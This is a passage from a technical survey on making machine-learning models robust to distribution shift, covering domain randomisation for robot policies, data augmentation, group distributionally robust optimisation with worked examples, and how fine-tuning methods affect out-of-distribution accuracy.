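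Plain training has also improved. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) calls the effectiveness of plain training a "persistent puzzle" and cites a 2025 result in which ERM++, a more carefully tuned version, outperforms all the recent leading methods on DomainBed. A new domain generalisation algorithm should therefore have to beat a well-tuned baseline that starts from the same pretrained model, and few have done so convincingly.

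Another weakness of DomainBed is that several of its datasets use artificial shifts. The DomainBed paper itself questions why anyone would train on photographs to classify cartoons when they could label a few cartoons. WILDS is a benchmark of ten datasets, including iWildCam and Camelyon17, with shifts that occur in practice. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), WILDS showed that large performance gaps remain under natural shifts, even for methods that do well on synthetic ones. Targeted augmentation set new records on two WILDS datasets, a better result than most specialised algorithms have achieved, but it required expert knowledge of each dataset.

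### Randomising a robot's surroundings

Robotics researchers can alter training data more freely than most, because much of it comes from simulators. In domain randomisation, they simulate the same task with many different textures, lights and layouts, so that a real kitchen or warehouse falls within the range the robot has trained on.

Most recent work concerns vision-language-action models, foundation models that take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. *RoboTwin 2.0* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) generates simulated demonstrations for two-armed robots and randomises the clutter, background textures, lighting, table height and wording of the instruction.

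They trained two existing models, RDT and Pi0, on 9,600 demonstrations from 32 tasks, using either clean scenes or randomised ones. Each model then saw 50 clean demonstrations of each new task before a test in randomised scenes. The average success rates were:

| | RDT | Pi0 |
|---|---|---|
| Released model, no extra pretraining | 18.8% | 22.5% |
| Extra pretraining in clean scenes | 14.6% | 24.9% |
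| Extra pretraining in randomised scenes | 24.8% | 29.1% |

Chen and colleagues report relative improvements of 31.9% and 29.3%, which compare the bottom row with the top one. Comparing the bottom row with the middle one is fairer because both use the same amount of data. By that measure, randomisation added about ten percentage points for RDT and four for Pi0. Some tasks got worse. For example, Pi0's success rate at moving a can next to a pot was 35% after clean pretraining but 22% after randomised pretraining. Even the best model in the table fails about seven times out of ten, so a robot trained this way can still be too unreliable to use.

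The results on a physical robot look more impressive. With ten real demonstrations per task, RDT succeeded in 9% of attempts on cluttered tables with unfamiliar backgrounds. Adding 1,000 randomised simulated demonstrations raised this to 42%. On clean tables with familiar backgrounds, success rose from 29.5% to 43%. The experiment did not include a model trained on 1,000 clean simulated demonstrations, so some of the gain may come from having a hundred times as much data. The larger gains in clutter suggest that the randomisation also contributed.

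*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on altered versions of LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks on which leading models succeed more than 95% of the time. It includes 10,030 altered tasks, each with one of seven kinds of change. A version of the model OpenVLA-OFT that scores 97.6% on the original tasks scored only 67.9% on the altered ones.

To make training data, they replayed the recorded movements from the original demonstrations in altered scenes and kept the runs that still succeeded, which left over 20,000. Fine-tuning on them had very uneven effects:

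| Kind of change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 55.6% | 92.8% |
| Sensor noise | 78.6% | 89.3% |
| Object layout | 68.7% | 77.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Background | 91.0% | 93.9% |
| Lighting | 92.7% | 94.9% |
| Robot's starting position | 21.7% | 30.3% |
| All tasks | 67.9% | 79.5% |

The large improvement on camera viewpoints is the best recent evidence that augmentation can repair a specific weakness. The test was fairly easy, though, because the training viewpoints differed from the test viewpoints by only 5 degrees. The 92.8% result may not hold for a warehouse that mounts its camera somewhere quite different.

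### Rewording instructions

Developers can also augment text by having a language model rewrite an instruction in several ways while keeping the original answer or action. Chen and colleagues combine varied sentence templates with 15 descriptions of each object, so a "sauce can" in one demonstration is called a "white plastic lid sauce can" in another. Chatbot developers can similarly add typos or paraphrases to training prompts, and some also train a model to give consistent answers across paraphrases.

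The difficulty is keeping the label correct after altering the data. A blurred photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but a small change of wording can change the meaning of a request. "Pause my subscription" is worded much like "cancel my subscription" but calls for a different action. One of Fei and colleagues' rewrites turns an instruction to push a plate to the front of the stove into an instruction to "propel the flat surface used for holding food" towards the area for adjusting the heat. A person who read only the rewrite might well push the plate somewhere else. If many rewrites are this loose, the model learns to act on guesses.

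Altering an image can also make its label wrong. A 6 turned upside down is a 9, so training a classifier on freely rotated handwritten digits will teach it to confuse the two. Gao and colleagues found that MixUp and CutMix, two generic methods that combine parts of different images, sometimes reduced performance, perhaps because they mixed up the cell shapes that pathologists rely on. Chen and colleagues guard against this kind of error by leaving out any clutter that looks like the target object, because an instruction to pick up "the can" has no single right answer when there are two cans.

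A less obvious failure occurs when the model ignores the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT coped well with reworded instructions before any augmentation. To find out why, Fei and colleagues gave it a blank instruction, and its success rate on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they then asked it to pick up a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero because the robot usually went for the original object.

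The model had learned which movement goes with which scene and made little use of the words. Paraphrase augmentation can't correct this, because it trains a model to act the same way however a request is worded, and a model that ignores the instruction already does so. The training data must also contain scenes in which a different instruction calls for a different action. For the same reason, a good score on paraphrased requests means little unless the model also changes its action when the meaning changes.

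Paraphrases that a language model generates for augmentation may also standardise the wording, as Romanou and colleagues warned. If they do, training on them will cover a narrower range of language than real users produce and leave out typos and odd spacing.

### Changes that nobody included

Fei and colleagues varied six things in training but not the robot's starting position, and the gain for that change was small, from 21.7% to 30.3%. Their procedure made the starting position hard to vary because movements recorded from one position don't generally work from another. They left out changes to the target object's position for a similar reason, because they could not generate reliable demonstrations automatically. Altering how a scene looks takes little effort when the right movements stay the same, but someone has to produce new demonstrations when those movements change.

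Other approaches can sometimes cover what augmentation misses. *ΔWAM* (2026) trains a model to predict what a robot's actions will do, and changes the training objective to give more weight to the parts of the prediction that respond to those actions. The model succeeds in 96.2% of LIBERO-Plus tasks with a changed starting position and 87.8% of all LIBERO-Plus tasks, while still succeeding in 98.2% of the original tasks. Its remaining weaknesses include changed viewpoints, where augmentation helped OpenVLA-OFT most. The two systems are too different to compare directly, but a developer might reasonably combine the two methods.

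Another option is to standardise the input instead of varying it. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a planner turns free-form instructions into simple steps for the part of the model that controls the robot arm. Only the planner then has to handle unusual wording.

A robot in a new building may also face several changes at once, such as a different camera angle and worse light. If each change alone left 80% of the normal success rate, and the effects were independent, both together would leave 64%. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 runs for each pair, and success was consistently lower than independence predicts. A developer who trains and tests with only one change at a time will probably overestimate how well the model performs in a new building.

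## What happens when training minimises the loss of the worst-served group?

Augmentation changes the training examples, but the model still learns by minimising an average loss, so training will still worsen results for a rare group when small gains on all the others lower the average. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, instead minimises the loss on whichever group has the highest loss. Researchers judge it by worst-group accuracy, which is the model's lowest accuracy on any group.

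### From the average loss to the worst group

Plain training assumes that future cases will come from the same distribution P as the training data. Its ideal goal is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big]$$

where 𝔼 stands for the expected value, or long-run average. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) drops the assumption. The developer specifies a set 𝒬 of distributions that the model might meet in use, and training minimises the loss under the worst of them:

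$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big]$$

The choice of 𝒬 matters a great deal. A developer could include every distribution within a certain distance of the training data, but Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, warn that this can make a model overly pessimistic, because it prepares for cases that will never occur. They build 𝒬 from known groups instead. In the support-ticket example, the groups could be urgent tickets in capitals, urgent tickets without capitals, and the same two kinds of non-urgent ticket. If each group g has its own distribution P_g, then 𝒬 contains every mixture of them:

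$$Q = \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g P_g, \qquad q_g \ge 0, \quad \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g = 1$$

A new office whose customers never write in capitals changes the proportions q_g, so 𝒬 already covers it.

The loss under a mixture is the weighted average of the groups' losses, L_g(θ), and a weighted average can't be larger than the largest number in it:

$$\sum_{g} q_g L_g(\theta) \;\le\; \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

The two sides are equal when all the weight is on the worst group. If three groups have losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1, for example, a mixture reaches 1.1 only when every case comes from the third group. The worst mixture is therefore always a single group (or a tie between several), and the goal reduces to

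$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; L_g(\theta)$$

A model whose worst group has a loss of 1.1 will have an average loss of at most 1.1, however the proportions of the groups change. The guarantee no longer applies if the contents of the groups change too, for example if urgent tickets start arriving in a language that no group contained.

### Two steps by hand

The simplest algorithm would train only on the worst group at each step, but Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier method of this kind was sometimes unstable. Their algorithm gives each group a weight and changes the weights gradually. In simplified form, each step is

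$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g \exp\big(\eta_q L_g(\theta)\big)}{\sum_h q_h \exp\big(\eta_q L_h(\theta)\big)}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \sum_g q_g \nabla L_g(\theta)$$

The first update multiplies each group's weight by a number that grows with that group's loss, then rescales the weights so they sum to 1. The second is an ordinary training step on the weighted loss. The two η's are step sizes.

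Suppose a model gives the same number, θ, as its answer to every case. The right answer is 0 for group A, 0.5 for group B and 2 for group C, and the loss is the squared error. Group A supplies 80% of the examples, and B and C supply 10% each. Plain training gives θ = 0.25, the average right answer across all examples, which leaves group C with a loss of 3.06.

Group DRO can start from θ = 0.25 with equal weights, η_q = 0.5 and η_θ = 0.1. Its first step multiplies the weights of A and B by exp(0.5 × 0.06) = 1.03 and the weight of C by exp(0.5 × 3.06) = 4.62. After rescaling, the weights are 0.15, 0.15 and 0.69. The weighted average of the right answers is 1.46, so the gradient is 2 × (0.25 − 1.46) = −2.42, and θ rises by 0.24 to 0.49.

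In the second step, the losses are 0.24, 0.00 and 2.27, so the multipliers are 1.13, 1.00 and 3.12. The weight of C grows to 0.87, the weighted right answer becomes 1.77, and θ rises to 0.75.

| | Weights of A, B, C | θ | Losses of A, B, C | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (plain training) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.06, 0.06, 3.06 | 0.36 |
| After step 1 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.24, 0.00, 2.27 | 0.42 |
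| After step 2 | 0.07, 0.06, 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.56, 0.06, 1.57 | 0.61 |
| Best worst-group loss | 0.50, 0.00, 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00, 0.25, 1.00 | 0.93 |

Later steps overshoot θ = 1. Group A then becomes the worst-served group, and its weight grows until θ comes back down. At the solution, A and C have equal losses and share the weight. Group B has no weight because small changes in its loss don't affect the maximum. The worst loss has fallen from 3.06 to 1.00, but the average loss has more than doubled.

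The algorithm uses random samples of the data instead of computing every group's full loss. Sagawa and colleagues report that it takes less than 5% longer than plain training for the same number of passes over the data. They prove that the worst-group loss at the average of its parameters approaches the lowest possible value when the loss function is convex (bowl-shaped). A neural network's loss is not convex, so the case for using the method on foundation models depends on experiments.

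### Birds, faces and sentence pairs

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three datasets, each with a known spurious feature:

- Waterbirds asks whether a photograph shows a waterbird or a landbird. The researchers pasted birds onto new backgrounds so that most waterbirds appear over water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.
- CelebA asks whether a celebrity has blond hair. Gender is the spurious feature, because only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.
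- MultiNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in the contradictions, so a model can learn to treat them as a sign of contradiction.

They fine-tuned ResNet-50, an image classifier, and BERT, a language model from 2018. The table shows average and worst-group test accuracy, in percent:

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
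|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training, to convergence | 97.3 / 60.0 | 94.8 / 41.1 | 82.5 / 65.7 |
| Group DRO, to convergence | 97.4 / 76.9 | 94.7 / 41.1 | 82.0 / 66.4 |
| Plain training, stopped early | 93.8 / 6.7 | 94.6 / 25.0 | 82.8 / 66.0 |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 93.2 / 86.0 | 91.8 / 88.3 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

With plain training, the model misclassified about 40% of the worst Waterbirds group but still averaged 97.3% accuracy. The average weights each group by its share of the training data, so misclassifying 40% of a group with 1.2% of the images lowers the average by only about half a point.

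Early-stopped group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 26 points on Waterbirds, 47 on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI, compared with plain training to convergence. Average accuracy fell by one to four points. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on the use.

The comparison between the two early-stopped models on Waterbirds, 6.7% against 86.0%, makes group DRO look much better than it is. Anyone who cared about waterbirds on land would continue plain training, which raises its accuracy on them from 6.7% to 60.0%. Sagawa and colleagues also made a fairer comparison by tuning each method for the worst group, and got 63.7% for plain training and 91.4% for group DRO. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) later reported 72.6% for plain training on the same dataset. Group DRO's advantage on Waterbirds is therefore still large, but probably closer to 20 or 30 points than to 80.

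### Why a perfect fit cancels the gain

Group DRO made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI when Sagawa and colleagues trained to convergence. A large neural network can fit its training data almost perfectly, including the rare groups. Once every training example has a loss near zero, the average loss and the worst-group loss are both near zero, so minimising one also minimises the other.

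The failure appears only on new data. Both CelebA models correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training images in their worst group, but only 41.1% of the test images. They had evidently memorised the 1,387 blond men without learning to recognise blond hair on other men. Waterbirds is a partial exception, since group DRO gained 17 points there despite fitting the training data perfectly.

Regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data, restores the gain. Two forms are penalising large parameters and stopping training early. The model must then get some training examples wrong, and the objective affects which ones. With a strong penalty on Waterbirds, plain training classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training images correctly, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. Accuracy on that group's test images was 21.3% for plain training and 84.6% for group DRO.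 Regularisation made plain training worse for this group and helped only when combined with group DRO. The form of regularisation also had to suit the model. Early stopping worked for BERT, but a stronger penalty did not.

Small groups are easier to memorise, so even a regularised model loses more accuracy on them when it moves to new data. In the Waterbirds model with the strong penalty, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding a term that shrinks with the number of examples in the group, n_g:

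$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \left\{ L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}$$

The largest Waterbirds group has 3,498 training images and the smallest has 56, so the smallest group's extra term is about eight times as large. The correction raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered the average from 96.6% to 93.7%. If C is too large, results improve on the small groups but worsen on the large ones.

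Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022) treat this as a general problem in *What You See is What You Get*. Reweighting and DRO change how a model behaves on its training data, which is useful only if the model behaves the same way on new data. They prove that differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can influence the trained model, makes behaviour on training data and new data similar. Private training caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise, which makes it difficult for the model to memorise a few blond men. On CelebA, sampling rare groups more often had little effect under ordinary training but worked as intended under private training.

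The guarantee itself is weak unless the privacy setting is very strict. For a privacy level ε, leaving out a small extra term, the average of any score between 0 and 1 can differ between training and test data by at most

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$$

The bound on the gap is 0.05 when ε = 0.1 but 0.46 when ε = 1, and a bound of 46 percentage points rules out very little. Kulynych and colleagues' practical method for group robustness adds noise to the gradients but has no formal guarantee. They report that it is competitive with the leading methods on five datasets.

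### Why fixed weights are not enough

A simpler remedy is to give every group equal total weight from the start, so that each waterbird on land counts for more. Sagawa and colleagues found that this did nearly as well as group DRO on Waterbirds (88.0% against 91.4%) and somewhat worse on CelebA (83.3% against 88.9%). On MultiNLI it scored 64.8%, below the 66.4% of plain training, apparently because it weighted a rare group so heavily that performance on the others fell.

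A group's size is a poor guide to how much weight it needs. In the three-group example, equal weights give θ = 0.83 and leave group C with a loss of 1.36, although a loss of 1.00 is possible. Weights of one half, zero and one half would give the right answer, but a developer can find them only by solving the group DRO problem first. When the loss is not convex, suitable fixed weights may not exist.

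### When nobody has labelled the groups

*Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) points out that group DRO requires a group label for every training example. These labels are expensive to collect even when the spurious feature is known. For CivilComments, a dataset for classifying online comments as toxic or not, someone has to label every comment with the demographic groups it mentions. Several methods try to work with fewer group labels.

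**The worst fraction of examples.** Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss over the fraction α of examples with the highest losses. For n examples it is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta) = \max_{q} \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\, \ell_i(\theta), \qquad 0 \le q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}, \quad \sum_i q_i = 1$$

With ten examples and α = 0.2, no example can have a weight above 0.5. The weighted loss is highest when the two worst examples each get half the weight, so if their losses are 4 and 2, the CVaR is 3. Risk-averse reinforcement learning applies the same idea to the worst rollouts. If α is no larger than the smallest group's share of the data, CVaR is at least as high as the worst-group loss. Reducing CVaR therefore lowers an upper bound on every group's loss, even if no one has identified the groups.

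In tests by Liu and colleagues, CVaR, which trains on the examples with the highest loss, did only slightly better than plain training on three of four datasets. On CelebA it raised worst-group accuracy from 47.2% to 64.4%, but average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 82.5%. An example can have a high loss for many reasons, including a wrong label or a blurred picture, so the highest-loss examples often come from outside the worst-served group. The set of highest-loss examples also changes during training. On Waterbirds, the worst-served group's share of it varied between 1% and 10%.

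**Training twice.** Liu and colleagues' own method, Just Train Twice, selects examples only once. It first trains an ordinary model briefly and lists the training examples that this model gets wrong. It then trains a second model, counting each listed example several times. A briefly trained model tends to learn the spurious feature first, so its mistakes include many examples for which that feature is misleading.

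On Waterbirds, the list of mistakes contained 87.5% of the worst group's examples. These made up 19.1% of the list but only about 1% of the training data. When Liu and colleagues swapped each listed image for another from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, so the choice of examples within each group mattered little. But when they updated the list every ten epochs (passes over the data) during the second training, worst-group accuracy fell to 77.1%, close to the result for CVaR.

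**Retraining the last layer.** In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argue that ordinary training usually learns the useful features but weights them badly. A classifier's earlier layers turn an image into features, and its last layer computes a weighted sum of them. A model trained this way scored 73.8% on the worst Waterbirds group, but 93.7% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. Even a model trained without any images of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water rose from 38.4% to 94%, which showed that it had learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight.

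Their method keeps all but the last layer of the plainly trained network and trains a new last layer on a small set with the same number of examples from each group. The background no longer predicts the label in this set, so its weight shrinks, as the weight on x₂ did when augmentation randomised it. Training the last layer takes only minutes on one graphics processor, even with over a million images.

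| Worst-group accuracy | Group labels needed | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | Validation set, for tuning | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| CVaR | Validation set, for tuning | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation set, for tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation set, for tuning and training | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
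| Group DRO | Training set and validation set | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

The last-layer figures come from Kirichenko and colleagues and the rest from Liu and colleagues. The two papers' plain baselines differ by up to about two points. Last-layer retraining matches or comes close to group DRO with far fewer labels, and it would be the sensible method to try first. The CivilComments column shows little about the methods, because simply balancing toxic and non-toxic comments does about as well as group DRO there, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

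None of these methods works without some group labels. When Liu and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, Just Train Twice's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. The method doesn't need many labels, and a validation set of 119 labelled Waterbirds images was enough to reach 86.9%. But someone has to know that the background is a spurious feature before labelling any images. IRM, which was meant to learn to ignore colour in Colored MNIST, had a similar problem with its settings.

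Last-layer retraining also works only if the earlier layers have learned the useful features. In one test, Kirichenko and colleagues joined an easy handwritten digit to a picture of a car or a truck. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, a new last layer could not fully recover the harder distinction between cars and trucks. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tests the method on realistic medical data and finds that it can improve the worst group's accuracy, but that the model remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

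The new layer should also learn from data that the earlier layers have not seen. Kirichenko and colleagues got clearly worse results when they reused the training set, presumably because the network's features look cleaner on examples it has already fitted. Nguyen's method therefore splits the training data, using one part to learn the features and the other to train the last layer. He reports that it consistently compares well with group DRO and Just Train Twice.

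### Choosing a language model's training data

The groups in pretraining are sources of text, such as Wikipedia, scientific papers and web pages. Minimising the worst raw loss over these sources would be a mistake, because some text is inherently hard to predict and its loss will stay high however long the model is trained. Training could then focus mostly on nearly random text.

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, use the excess loss instead, which is a model's loss minus the loss of a reference model on the same text. A source with a loss of 3.0 has an excess of only 0.1 if the reference model gets 2.9. A source with a loss of 1.5 has an excess of 0.5 if the reference gets 1.0, so there is more left to learn from it. The method has three steps:

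1. Train a small reference model on the usual mixture of sources.
2. Train a second small model with group DRO on the excess loss, and record the average weight of each source over the course of training.
3. Discard both small models, and train a large model in the ordinary way on data mixed in those proportions.

Xie and colleagues used two models with 280 million parameters each to choose the training data mixture for a model with 8 billion. On The Pile, a collection of 22 text sources, the share of general web pages from one source rose from 11% to 61%, while the share of scientific papers from arXiv fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. The large model's average accuracy on five question-answering and text-completion tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher than with the usual mixture. It took 75,000 training steps to reach the accuracy that a model trained on the usual mixture reached after 200,000.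 Training the two small models added about 8% to the computation.

The large model predicted text from all 22 sources better, including those whose share had fallen. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model loses little when it sees less of very predictable text, which needs few examples, or of nearly random text, which offers little to learn. What it learns from the sources in between can then improve its predictions on all of them. In the three-group example, the worst group could improve only if the average got worse, but evidently that is not always true.

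The proportions themselves may not mean much. With a small 1-billion-parameter model, the method favoured a different source of web text. On another dataset with only eight sources, the first round did about as well as equal proportions, and only a second round matched proportions that other researchers had tuned on the test tasks.

DoReMi uses a worst-case method mainly to improve average performance. It also lowers loss on every source, which makes the model modestly more robust to a changing mix of topics. But Xie and colleagues did not test whether the large model answers more consistently or handles odd phrasing better, so the 6.5-point gain is not evidence that it is more dependable in either way.

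### Groups of people with different preferences

Fine-tuning on human preferences has a similar problem, because people disagree about which answers are better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers in which a person preferred y_w to y_l. It first compares how likely each answer y to a question x is under the model in training, π_θ, and under the model before this stage, π_ref:

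$$d(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The loss for one pair is then

$$-\log p, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(d(y_w)-d(y_l))}}$$

where β is a constant and p is the probability that the model implicitly assigns to the person's preference. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to give the preferred answer and less likely to give the other.

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the average of this loss with its maximum over groups of people, such as demographic groups or teams in a company. Its algorithm multiplies the weights of high-loss groups, much as Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm does. It also corrects for group size, so a small group doesn't lose influence just because it seldom appears in a random sample.

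Suppose that, for some question, 90% of people prefer answer 1 and 10% prefer answer 2, and the model can't tell who is asking. Plain DPO gives the model a 90% preference for answer 1, so the majority has a loss of −log 0.9 = 0.11 and the minority has a loss of −log 0.1 = 2.30. Minimising the worse of the two losses moves the preference to 50%, where both groups have a loss of 0.69. The model then treats the two groups equally but serves neither well, because it favours neither answer.

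Ramesh and colleagues avoid this by adding the person's group to the prompt, so that the model can learn a different answer for each group. In their experiments on global opinion data, the method significantly improved results for the worst-served groups and reduced the imbalance between groups. They acknowledge that the objective may be too conservative and may lower average performance, and they explore a compromise between it and minimising the average loss. A developer would need to know each user's group when the model is used.

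A recent application does not show that the worst-group objective itself helps. In *FinRegQA-EU*, Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues (2026) used several methods to train a Llama 3.2 model to answer questions about European financial regulation. Ordinary fine-tuning produced the answers that other language models rated highest, but with three times as many citations, most of them unsupported. Plain DPO and Group Robust Preference Optimization both gave more concise answers and more accurate citations. Since plain DPO also made these improvements, they probably came from training on preferences, not from the treatment of groups.

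### Grouping problems by difficulty

*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies group DRO to reinforcement learning without group labels. It groups mathematics problems by how often the model has recently solved them within eight attempts. Problems change groups as the model improves, so the worst-served group is not a fixed kind of problem, let alone a fixed kind of user.

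They test two uses of these groups separately. The first multiplies the GRPO scores of rollouts in high-loss groups, so that these problems affect the model more. The second instead changes how many rollouts each group gets, keeping the average at four per problem. Their analysis suggests allocating rollouts in proportion to the square root of a group's variance, a measure of how noisy its training signal is. If two equally large groups have variances of 1 and 9, each problem in the first should get two rollouts and each problem in the second should get six.

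Panaganti and colleagues trained three sizes of the Qwen3 model on about 14,100 problems. Compared with ordinary GRPO, the first method improved pass@8 by an average of 10.6% and the second by 10.1%. These are relative gains, equal to between five and seven and a half percentage points. They come from the best checkpoint of each run, which may overstate them somewhat.

A gain in pass@8 does not show that a model has become more dependable. The metric counts a problem as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeds, so a model that used to fail all eight and now fails seven gets full credit, even though a person who asks once would hardly notice the difference.

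Panaganti and colleagues also report the mean score over the eight attempts, which reflects typical performance. The table shows the first method's results, with the mean taken as a simple average over six benchmark scores:

| Model size | Mean score, GRPO | Mean score, reweighted | pass@8, GRPO | pass@8, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 25.8% | 29.7% | 50.7% | 55.7% |
| 4 billion | 38.0% | 43.6% | 56.3% | 63.7% |
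| 8 billion | 43.6% | 46.9% | 62.0% | 67.6% |

Typical performance also clearly improved. In a smaller experiment with fixed groups of MATH benchmark problems, single-attempt accuracy in the worst group rose from about 33.9% to 39.6%. This measure is closer to the one Sagawa and colleagues used, and the result is better evidence for the method than the pass@8 figures.

Neither result shows whether the models became more consistent, since models can have the same mean score but differ in consistency, as models A and B in the first section do. At each model size, pass@8 rose by more than the mean, which suggests that at least some of the gain came from problems the models now solve occasionally. Panaganti and colleagues don't report pass^8, which would measure consistency, but they could compute it from the samples they already have.

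## How do the fine-tuning method and the architecture affect robustness?

Diverse pretraining data made CLIP robust, but fine-tuning can undo part of that. Fine-tuning a broad model on a narrow task usually raises its accuracy on data like the new training examples and may lower it on everything else. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, 2021) fine-tuned a large version of CLIP on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Accuracy on new ImageNet photographs rose from 76.6% to 86.2%, but average accuracy on five shifted test sets, which include sketches and artworks of the same kinds of object, fell from 73.4% to 68.6%.

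Developers can try to avoid this loss by changing how they fine-tune. They can also change the architecture so that the model performs better on unfamiliar inputs, or at least makes less confident predictions about them.

### Why fine-tuning can distort good features

A network's last layer combines the features from the earlier layers into an answer. A new task usually has new categories, so the developer replaces this layer with a new one whose weights start out random or zero. Linear probing trains only the new layer. Last-layer retraining, from the previous section, does the same with group-balanced data. Full fine-tuning trains all the layers at once.

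Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain why full fine-tuning can do worse under shift. A model with two inputs is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose the right answer is always 2(x₁ + x₂), and the model computes

$$\hat y = v\,(b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2)$$

The pretrained feature is the ideal one, x₁ + x₂, so b₁ = b₂ = 1. The new last layer starts at v = 0, and x₂ = 0 in every fine-tuning example.

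Linear probing changes only v. Setting v = 2 fits the training data, and because the pretrained feature was already correct, the model also predicts correctly when x₂ is no longer 0.

Full fine-tuning changes v, b₁ and b₂ together:

1. The gradient for b₂ is proportional to x₂, which is 0 in all the training examples, so b₂ stays at 1.
2. Raising v and raising b₁ both reduce the error, so both rise. With very small steps, b₁² − v² keeps its starting value of 1.
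3. Training stops when v × b₁ = 2, which happens at v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60.

The model now computes 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which fits the training data perfectly. But for an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, it outputs 1.25 instead of 2, because the new last layer suits the changed b₁ but no longer suits the unchanged b₂. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

If v starts at 2 instead, the error is zero from the first step, so training doesn't change the parameters. This suggests that one remedy is to train the last layer first and then fine-tune all the layers. The first stage takes little extra computation.

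Real pretrained features are never ideal, so full fine-tuning also has an advantage, because it can correct them. For two-layer linear models, Kumar and colleagues prove that full fine-tuning does better than linear probing on familiar data and worse under a large shift, as long as the pretrained features are good. They then tested all three methods on image classifiers. The table shows average accuracy on six familiar test sets and ten shifted ones:

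| | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Last layer first, then all layers | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Training the last layer before fine-tuning the whole model gave the highest average score on both familiar and unfamiliar data. It scored lower than full fine-tuning on one familiar test set, a collection of satellite images (51.8% versus 56.5%).

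Linear probing's seven-point lead over full fine-tuning under shift comes mostly from three of the ten datasets. For example, when the training images were sketches and the test images were photographs, paintings and clip art, linear probing scored 79.7% and full fine-tuning 55.5%. But on CIFAR-10.1, which closely resembles its training dataset, full fine-tuning scored almost ten points higher. A developer who expects only small changes therefore has little reason to freeze the pretrained features.

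Stopping fine-tuning earlier does not solve the problem. Even when Kumar and colleagues chose the stopping point and learning rate using the shifted test data, which a developer wouldn't have, full fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

The measurements only partly support the explanation. On one dataset of animal photographs, full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The features of familiar images moved more, as predicted, but the difference is much smaller than in the example above, where the features moved in one direction and not at all in the other. Training the last layer before full fine-tuning made both movements about 17 times smaller.

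CLIP's results on ImageNet also suggest that a random last layer isn't the whole cause. CLIP can classify images without fine-tuning by comparing an image with captions such as "a photo of a lemon". Wortsman and colleagues built the initial last layer from these captions, so it was already good before fine-tuning, but full fine-tuning still lowered accuracy under shift by almost five points.

### Averaging the old weights with the new ones

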